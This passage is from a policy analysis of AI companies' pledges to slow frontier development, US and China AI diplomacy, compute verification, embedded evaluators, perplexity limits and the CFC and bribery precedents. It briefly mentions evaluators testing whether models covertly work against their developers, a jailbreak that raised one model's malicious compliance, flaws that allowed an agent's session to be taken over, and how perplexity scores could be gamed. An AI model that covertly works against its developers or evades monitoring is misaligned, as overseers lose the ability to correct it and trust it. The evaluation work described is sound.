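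5. **Pacing.** Regulators could halt the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He left the thresholds for an agency to set.

Under these principles, federal law would set a minimum, states would remain mostly free to pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for negligence. The principles reversed much of Anthropic's October draft. They either correct that draft or suggest that the company's chief executive and its lobbyists want different things.

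The proposed measures would also largely meet Anthropic's own condition. Evaluators inside every American frontier company could confirm that rivals had slowed, and the waiting period would make them all slow a little. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI thought the proposed waits were still too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that regulators cannot judge models case by case because nobody knows how to reliably measure what a model might do. They thought companies might carry on as dangerously as before "with a stamp of approval" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

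thezvi worried that developers would satisfy the risk-assessment rule with paperwork. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. If so, a law would need independent auditors with the authority to reject a report, as well as a duty to write one.

Amodei promised to make passing as much of this programme as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock, whose view of the company had hardened since October, predicted that Anthropic would in practice keep opposing strong laws. He said all its past lobbying was consistent with wanting to race with as little oversight as possible. This goes too far, because Anthropic fought the 2025 federal attempt to override state laws and supported safety bills in several states, which a company that only wanted to avoid oversight would not have done. But he is right that the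 October draft was the only federal safety bill its lobbyists had promoted, and it did little of what Amodei's essay asked for. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so it has the means to promote a stronger bill. Bullock suggested that others write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

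### Google, Meta and xAI

The remaining frontier developers matter even when they have promised nothing, because Anthropic's condition requires everybody near the frontier to slow down.

Google's record is mixed. Hassabis personally promoted his proposed standards body to officials, but Google, like OpenAI, had asked the White House in March 2025 for a national framework that would override state laws on frontier AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, donates to both parties through its own political committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

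Meta planned to put $65 million into state elections through its own committees, including $20 million for California. It later took back $25 million, thezvi reports, as public opinion turned against the industry. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. Meta has not promised to slow down if others do, so its conduct doesn't break such a promise, but it does make the other companies' conditions for slowing down harder to meet.

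Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security part of the European code. It also sued to overturn Colorado's AI Act, as did the Justice Department. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a milder law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The original act was mainly about discrimination by automated systems, so the suit is weak evidence of Musk's views on catastrophic risk. His support for SB 1047 in 2024 and for Amodei's essay in 2026 is better evidence, though his company has done little to turn either into law.

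### Chips for China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has not always kept to this policy, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful older chip. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter limits more persistently than any other frontier developer. Amodei's November essay backed three bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), and he also wants to restrict China's remote use of data centres abroad.

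Google complained in 2025 that export rules burdened American cloud companies. OpenAI has supported export controls on China but has emphasized selling American AI to the rest of the world more.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a larger American lead over China could help the world slow AI development. If Chinese developers are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and the government hesitates to pass safety rules for fear of losing its advantage. A wide lead would ease both problems. Anthropic also thinks talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead.

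The company argues that chips are the best way to widen the lead, because Chinese laboratories have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data but too little computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study suggests that, under tighter controls, America could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

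Anthropic adds that Chinese developers have been less careful. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In a government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are old by the field's standards, but they give some reason to worry about which developers get ahead.

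A lead over China does not remove the pressure from American rivals, who overtake one another every few weeks. The present lead has not persuaded the American government to slow down either. Chinese models were months behind throughout 2026, yet Bessent still cited China as his reason for refusing a pause. Anthropic could answer that several months is too little and that a lead of one or two years would persuade the government. It might, but politicians who want to win may want to protect a longer lead too.

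Chip controls could help or hinder negotiations with Beijing. To see how they could help, suppose Beijing values overtaking the United States at 10 points and a joint slowdown at 2. If China has a 30 per cent chance of overtaking, racing is worth an average of 3 points, so Beijing refuses the slowdown. If chip controls cut that chance to 10 per cent, racing is worth 1 point and Beijing accepts.

This is Anthropic's argument, but it assumes that Beijing trusts the offer. Suppose Beijing sees only a 40 per cent chance that Washington would keep the agreement once it was so far ahead, and that a broken agreement would be worth nothing to Beijing. The offer is then worth 0.8 points, so Beijing races. With these numbers, a larger lead produces an agreement only if Beijing thinks Washington is more likely than not to keep it.

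Anthropic's language makes that trust harder to earn. The company said the United States needed a lead to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. In his June essay, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and make staying outside less and less attractive. He hoped the whole world would eventually join, but such passages lend support to the Global Times' reading of his plan.

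Export controls, like NATO's missiles, are more likely to produce a treaty if Washington is willing to trade them away. But Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which keeps them out of the bargain. If Beijing expects to fall further behind, it has a reason to settle early, but only if the settlement on offer would lift the controls.

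Chip controls have not prevented all cooperation with China, which counts against the strongest form of this objection. In September 2026, while the controls were still in force, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline requires much less of China than a limit on its best models would, and the agreement gives little idea of what China would accept in return for slowing down.

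The controls may also help with inspection later. The Chip Security bill would require exporters to be able to confirm where advanced chips are, and a treaty that limited computing power would need similar information. On balance, tight controls make a slowdown among democracies somewhat more likely, because those countries could slow down for longer before China caught up. But the controls make an agreement with China less likely as long as Anthropic and its allies in Congress treat them as permanent.

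### Which acts helped

The table judges each act by whether it made a joint slowdown, or the checks that one would need, more likely.

| Company | Act | Effect on the condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lobbying on the EU's AI Act, 2022 | Less likely | It sought to spare general-purpose models the strictest duties |
| OpenAI | Opposition to SB 1047, 2024 | Less likely | It helped to defeat common rules for the largest developers |
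| OpenAI | Requests to the White House and Senate, 2025 | Less likely | It wanted relief from state law and no approval before release |
| OpenAI | Support for SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | Slightly more likely | The bills would help create assessors who could compare rivals |
| OpenAI | Support for mandatory federal rules, September 2026 | More likely | Outside reviews would show whether rivals meet common standards |
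| OpenAI's president | Gifts to Leading the Future | Less likely | The network campaigned against the author of a frontier safety law |
| Anthropic | Letters on SB 1047, 2024 | Neither | It weakened the bill, then gave it hesitant support |
| Anthropic | Defence of state laws and support for SB 53, 2025 | More likely | It kept binding rules possible and made rivals disclose their practices |
| Anthropic | Gifts to Public First Action, 2026 | More likely | The group supports politicians who want more oversight |
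| Anthropic | Draft federal bill, October 2026 | Less likely | It competed with a bill that had stronger powers |
| Anthropic | Five principles, November 2026 | More likely, if it lobbies for them | They would put evaluators in every frontier company and impose a common wait |
| Anthropic | Pressure for tighter chip controls | More likely among democracies, less likely with China | A longer lead leaves more room to slow, but Beijing has less reason to trust an offer |
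| Google | Request to override state laws, 2025 | Less likely | It would have removed state rules on frontier AI before strong federal ones existed |
| Google | Proposal for a US testing body, July 2026 | More likely | Compulsory tests would apply to every developer selling in America |
| Meta | Election spending, 2026 | Less likely | It backed the industry's preferred candidates in states that were writing AI laws |
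| xAI | Suit over Colorado's AI Act | Neither | The act dealt mainly with discrimination |

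## Whether governments would agree and could check compliance

Anthropic expects to slow down once its rivals verifiably do, and OpenAI wants to know that other laboratories work to comparable standards. Companies could arrange some of this among themselves, but a slowdown that included China would need the US and Chinese governments to want a limit and be able to catch anyone who broke it.

### What Washington has accepted

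The day after President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke at the Security Council against a global regulator. He urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions, and to cooperate mainly by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

Six days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no law enforces it.

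The Accord has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI cited the Accord in November when it let outside assessors into the company, and Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own. But a company could withdraw without breaking any law, and an agreement between the US government and American companies gives the Chinese government no right to see the auditors' findings.

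The administration seems to object more to foreign authority over American companies than to outside checks. Over the summer it held back some models itself, and in September it encouraged companies to accept auditors. An agreement that left enforcement to Washington might therefore win enough support in the United States, but one that let an international agency send inspectors to California would not.

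### What Beijing has accepted

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. He emphasised coordinating national rules and sharing AI with poorer countries, and did not propose inspectors who could stop a training run.

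Beijing risks little by supporting a world body when Washington is almost certain to refuse one. Beijing's support has the same weakness as a company's promise to slow down if everybody else does. An offer to let foreigners check China's own developers would be more informative.

The United States and China have agreed to a smaller step, a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for defusing serious AI incidents. The agreement came out of a summit at the White House, where Trump received Xi Jinping on 24 September. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to The Express Tribune, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Beijing's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

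The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). It did promise that the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Two months after the summit, neither government had announced a limit on training.

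Even to use their planned AI incident channel, the US and China would each first need a system requiring their companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thought one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

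The American half of Triolo's first step is an incident-reporting law. Lehane asked for one on OpenAI's behalf in September, and the FRONTIER Act would create one, but Congress had not passed such a law by early December. A company that wants cooperation with China can therefore start by lobbying for one.

### What both would accept

Other governments want more oversight. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. But the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a proposal. France called for an international framework, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for independent oversight. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue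 on AI, but neither can carry out inspections.

For now, Washington and Beijing would probably agree only to warn each other about accidents, compare tests and declare that people should stay in control. The United States would not accept a limit on frontier training, since Bessent has said "We can't pause". China may not accept one either, although nobody has made Beijing an offer that would show this. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He said that America is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

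A hotline can still lead to a stronger agreement. Washington and Moscow set one up in June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and that August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. The three governments banned the tests they could detect from a distance, so the prospects for a similar agreement on AI depend partly on how much of its development governments can monitor that way.

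### Finding the computers

Training a frontier model requires large numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies make nearly all of the best ones. An inspector would start with those companies' sales records, match the chips' serial numbers to data centres, and visit a random sample of the sites to check whether the chips were there.

Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so a run at the limit would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. If a country owned 5 million such chips and inspectors could account for 98 per cent of them, the country could use the missing 100,000 to break the treaty in a month.

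A site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the site would use 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment, and grid operators know where the electricity goes. OpenAI was right in 2023 that tracking computing power and energy would make an inspectorate more practical.

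Smaller sites are harder to detect. A hall with 5,000 chips uses 7 megawatts and looks like any other data centre from above. But it would need 19 months to complete the forbidden training run, which gives inspectors and intelligence agencies plenty of time to find it and unhappy employees plenty of time to report it.

Better training methods would shorten that time. If they cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the same 5,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 64 days two years later. That run would use only about a ninth of the permitted operations, so it would be legal unless the parties had lowered the limit. They would have to keep lowering it and could only guess by how much.

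### Checking what the computers are doing

Knowing where the chips are does not tell an inspector what they are doing. The inspector could keep accounts, much as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium:

*unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared training − declared customer use − downtime*

A site with 100,000 chips can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner declares 50 million for training, 15 million for customers and 3 million for maintenance, 4 million are unexplained. That is about 6 per cent of the chip-hours needed for a forbidden training run, so a gap in one month proves little, but the same gap every month would add up to a whole run in a year and a half.

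The inspector also has to test whether the declarations are true. A developer can save copies of a model at intervals during training and record the data used in between. The inspector then picks random intervals, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each one, and checks that the result matches the copy at the end. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of 1,000 intervals, checking 50 of them has a 92 per cent chance of exposing it and takes a twentieth of the computing used in the original run.

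Checking the records would work best if the developer handed over its model, data and code, but these are what it least wants a foreign inspector to see. The check would therefore have to run on a sealed machine that both sides trusted and that revealed only whether the records matched. Nobody has yet shown that such a machine could withstand attacks by a determined state.

Two reports from 2025 differ mainly in emphasis. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues, found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need substantial preparation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people,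 including whistleblowers. The report warned that engineers had yet to build or seriously test much of the technology.

Governments could therefore begin checking compliance quite soon, using chip records, satellite images, power data, site visits and interviews. Confidential checks on what the chips are computing would take longer, and Amodei thinks the dangerous period could begin within a year.

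Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the secret uranium enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. A large hidden AI project would also employ many people who might talk. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. But an engineer in China who told a foreign inspector about a secret project might be prosecuted for leaking state secrets, and so might an American who worked on a classified one.

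Some of the most important work would still escape detection. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and on a meter this looks a lot like answering customers. So does research by AI agents. An inspector who saw 50,000 chips running coding agents could not tell whether the agents were fixing a bank's software or designing the next frontier model.

A better algorithm can be a few pages long and have no noticeable effect on a developer's electricity use. A developer could obey a limit on training, discover a much more efficient method through small experiments, and use it the day the treaty lapsed. A treaty that limited only large training runs would therefore leave recursive self-improvement, the danger Amodei worries about most, largely unchecked.

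### Outsiders at the next desk

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, are attractive mainly because they could see research that no satellite or meter would detect. Amodei wanted them to examine how a company trains its models, as well as the finished products.

By the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI had let some in.

| Company | Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
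| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and assess its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's tests of alignment after training are good enough |
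| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training |

Anthropic has gone further by giving six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can redact narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may publicly object that it has removed too much. Evaluators at the lowest of the company's three access levels, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

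METR is not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it can share them when they matter enough (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Excluding architecture is understandable, but a better architecture is one of the advances that counting chips would not detect.

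OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. The one with Apollo lasts four months and covers a team of six, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

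OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to freely, and it can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to meet other employees, that no standards yet existed for such assessments, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

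Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access, but these terms do not. They are still better than the usual arrangement, in which outsiders test a finished model shortly before its release. METR can choose what to look for in one of its two assessments at OpenAI, and Transluce plans to study in 2027 how the company uses test results to decide whether to release a model.

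These arrangements might satisfy an American rival, but a Chinese official would have more reasons to doubt them. The companies chose the evaluators, who work under contract and can lose their access when it ends. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside big banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers. METR, an American non-profit, works for neither the American nor the Chinese government, so it cannot compel the companies to do anything, and Chinese officials would have to take its word for what had been redacted.

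Replacing METR with government inspectors would create a different problem, because inspectors could exploit the security flaws they found. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that these flaws, combined with another trick, let an attacker take over the agent's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI was glad to hear this from what it called an allied government, but an inspector from a rival government with the same skill and access could keep such flaws secret and use them.

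Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other they systematically probed its online systems. METR believes the attackers took nothing sensitive in either incident, but a group that works inside several frontier developers will attract more skilled hackers.

A US-China agreement would probably need teams from both countries, or from a third country that both trusted, working under the same rules in American and Chinese laboratories. Neither government has accepted anything close to that so far.

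### A number for capability

An inspector who gets into a laboratory needs something to measure. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Suppose the next two words of a text are "heavy" and "rain", and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 before seeing them. Their product is 1/16. The square root, taken because there are two words, is 1/4, and its inverse is the perplexity, 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

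In general, for *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

*perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)*

OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki gave scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing important new results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

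OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go beyond until they can monitor their models better, for example with a method that replaces reading a model's chain of thought. Reuters found that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still did not set the first threshold.

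Perplexity has one big advantage over counting chips, because it improves when a new algorithm makes training more efficient, even if the computing power stays the same and whoever discovers the algorithm. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of such discoveries as early as 2027, and says AI has already contributed to the design of OpenAI's newest models. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit.

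Pachocki concedes that the measure also misses advances outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything that made OpenAI's models better at reasoning in those years.

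A better score also doesn't always mean a more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better score only if its accuracy rises enough to justify the confidence. The invented models below choose between two possible next words.

| Model | First choice is right | Probability it gives its first choice | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
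| A | 90% | 90% | 1.38 |
| B | 90% | 99.9% | 2.00 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 1.65 |
| D | 90% | 60% | 1.74 |

C is right less often than B but has the better score, because B pays heavily for being almost certain when it is wrong.

Companies normally want a low perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models seem less capable than they are. A developer could cheat by deliberately flattening a model's probabilities, and D could be model A altered in this way. It would make the same choices and be right just as often, yet appear much further from the limit. An inspector could undo the flattening with full access to the model, but not with only the perplexity score.

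Comparing companies is harder still, because models read text in pieces called tokens, and developers divide text differently. Suppose two models each give the same eight-letter phrase an overall probability of 1/256. If one divides the phrase into four tokens and the other into eight, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predicted it equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that laboratories might have to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the uncertainty by the length of the text rather than the number of tokens, so both models score 1.

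The choice of text also matters. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which rivals can't normally see. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI let it use the same test and both companies divide text in the same way. An international test would need text that no developer had trained on, and someone to keep it secret.

Even with a perfect comparison, governments would not know where to set the limit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki adds that the lowest possible score is unknown, and that smaller improvements will bring larger gains in ability as models approach it. People could therefore use perplexity to show that a developer had passed an agreed point, but they would need other tests to decide whether that point was dangerous.

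Publishing the scores was still a concession by OpenAI, because it showed competitors how its pretraining was going. Anthropic has not published similar scores. thezvi reports that Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, and that securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December because it recently sold shares. He also found that its prospectus says the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The disclaimer makes it harder for investors to sue Anthropic if it keeps racing, which removes a penalty that could have made its promise more credible.

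Foreign governments can already make some of these measurements without permission. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open, so American officials can download them and calculate their bits per byte on any text. Chinese officials cannot do the same with the leading American models, because the developers keep them on their own servers.

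## How two earlier industries called for international rules

American companies have twice come to support a treaty after facing rules at home that their foreign competitors did not face. Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, resisted limits for more than a decade. Exporters who could no longer legally bribe foreign officials complained for two decades that their rivals still could. Both cases help show when an industry's call for international rules leads to restraint and when it delays restraint.

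### Ozone: a ban and then a stall

CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the world's largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Like several of the AI companies' pledges, this one let the company judge whether its own condition had been met. Meanwhile, DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science.

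In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols. European producers kept selling them for aerosols, and the ban lost American producers an estimated 20 per cent of the global market. But it helped the ozone layer. DuPont later acknowledged that the American ban, together with generally milder measures in some other countries, kept world CFC production below its 1974 peak through 1983.

In April 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would propose capping American production of chlorofluorocarbons at the 1979 level. Its deputy administrator told a meeting in Oslo that no country could solve the problem alone, however severe its measures (Blum (1980), in *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). By the agency's figures, the United States produced only about a third of world emissions. If it cut its own emissions by 70 per cent and no other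 country acted, the eventual loss of ozone would fall only from 32 to 26 per cent, according to Rabin, in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*.

EPA feared that doing nothing would make other countries think it wasn't worried, while a large American cut might make them think the problem was solved. It therefore proposed to freeze production immediately and make deeper cuts once foreign producers took similar steps. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which would be longer if the law required that of everyone, has much the same structure.

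Opponents could easily use EPA's figures to argue that American limits were pointless without foreign ones. But the main reason producers gave for delay was scientific: they wanted no further rules until measurements showed significant ozone loss. Rabin pointed out that emissions might already have passed a tolerable level by then. DuPont helped to organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist EPA's plan. The plan then stalled, as new scientific reports lowered the expected ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent and the Reagan administration showed little interest in more regulation.

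DuPont's search for CFC substitutes also stalled. The company spent about $70 million on it in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), but stopped the funding when the threat of regulation faded. Customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

### What changed in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody yet knew whether CFCs had caused it, but it alarmed the public far more than predictions of a gradual decline had. In 1986 EPA replaced its stalled proposal with a plan to consider national rules alongside the treaty talks, according to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). That June, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. Joe Steed, one of those scientists, and Kevin Fay,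 the Alliance's director, concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

In September the Alliance accepted an international limit. DuPont followed with a statement on 26 September supporting a UN protocol to limit emissions worldwide, because "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". The company still saw no immediate danger from current emissions. It said that, given the right incentives, producers could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years.

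Supporting a treaty was also a way for DuPont to avoid stricter American rules. The company wanted to hold production at its current level, while EPA said only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. EPA wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, and DuPont preferred 20 to 30. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the company favoured a treaty weakened by compromise over a faster phase-out under American law.

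The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its members to halving production by the end of the century. A DuPont spokeswoman still said the cuts were unnecessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. When EPA proposed American rules to implement the treaty, Fay praised the agency for having "stuck closely to the international accord" (the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*). The treaty made foreign competitors accept limits, but it also gave American producers an argument against anything stricter at home. AI companies could likewise use weak international standards to oppose stricter domestic ones.

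In March 1988 an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, though it gave no timetable. Three senators had written shortly before to remind the company of its 1974 pledge, but DuPont denied that their letter had influenced it (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). The pledge was useful mainly for embarrassing the company in 1988, since it had not made DuPont stop in 1979, when the National Academy of Sciences predicted an ozone loss of about 16 per cent.

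### Was it the science or the money?

DuPont said it was following the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had largely made the decision in 1986, partly for commercial reasons. CFCs had become a low-margin product, and DuPont expected the substitutes, which few companies had the skill and capital to make, to sell for five to ten times as much. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* also says that DuPont encouraged rules that raised its rivals' costs. Smith (1998) found DuPont's real strategy hard to determine because the company explained itself differently to different audiences.

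DuPont had already identified a number of substitutes by 1980, yet it fought EPA's proposal that year, so the hope of profit doesn't explain the timing of its later support for a treaty. By 1986 the scientific evidence and the threat of regulation were much stronger. The substitutes better explain why DuPont responded by supporting a treaty instead of fighting again.

The profits were also less certain than critics suggested. Electronics companies switched to water-based solutions for cleaning their circuit boards, or stopped cleaning them, without waiting for DuPont's replacement. Congress taxed the windfall profits that came from CFCs becoming scarcer, and later restricted some of the substitutes.

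DuPont's motives mattered less for protecting the ozone layer than the limits it had to obey. In 1990, governments tightened those limits by agreeing to end CFC production by 2000, and they set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the alliance between DuPont and environmentalists as one of "the green and the greedy". An AI company with mixed motives could be just as useful in securing a treaty, as long as someone else set the limits.

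### Bribery: the law came first

In the mid-1970s, investigations that grew out of Watergate revealed that many American companies had paid foreign officials to win business. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made such bribes a crime. Most foreign competitors faced no similar law, and some European governments let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. American companies complained that they had to compete "with one hand tied behind their backs" (Euromoney's *Anti-corruption law goes global*).

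They could escape this disadvantage if Congress weakened the law or if other countries adopted it. In 1988 Congress weakened the law by narrowing companies' liability for payments made by their agents. It also told the president to seek an agreement among the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Salimbene calls the American effort to enlist other governments after 1977 a "solitary struggle". The effort succeeded only after the Cold War had ended and corruption scandals had shaken several other countries.

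Governments signed the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997, stating in its preamble that bribery ["distorts international competitive conditions"]. Each member makes foreign bribery a crime, prosecutes offenders itself and submits to reviews by the others; the convention created no international inspectorate.

The convention also strengthened the American law. In 1998 Congress extended the Act to foreigners who further a bribe while on American territory, according to the OECD's *Review of Implementation of the Convention and 1997 Recommendation*. Brewster (2017) argues that the treaty gave American prosecutors the legitimacy to pursue foreign companies as well as American ones, so they could enforce the law much more vigorously without putting American companies at a disadvantage. By 2017, foreign companies had received seven of the ten largest penalties under the Act.

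Complaints about competition continued after the convention. Twenty years after the signing, an American business group objected that its members had to compete with companies from countries outside the convention (USCIB's *Business at OECD Calls for Action Against Corruption*). China, for example, has never joined. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a 180-day halt to new cases under the Act, arguing that it harmed American competitiveness. The Justice Department later resumed enforcement under narrower guidelines.

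### Why a rule at home matters

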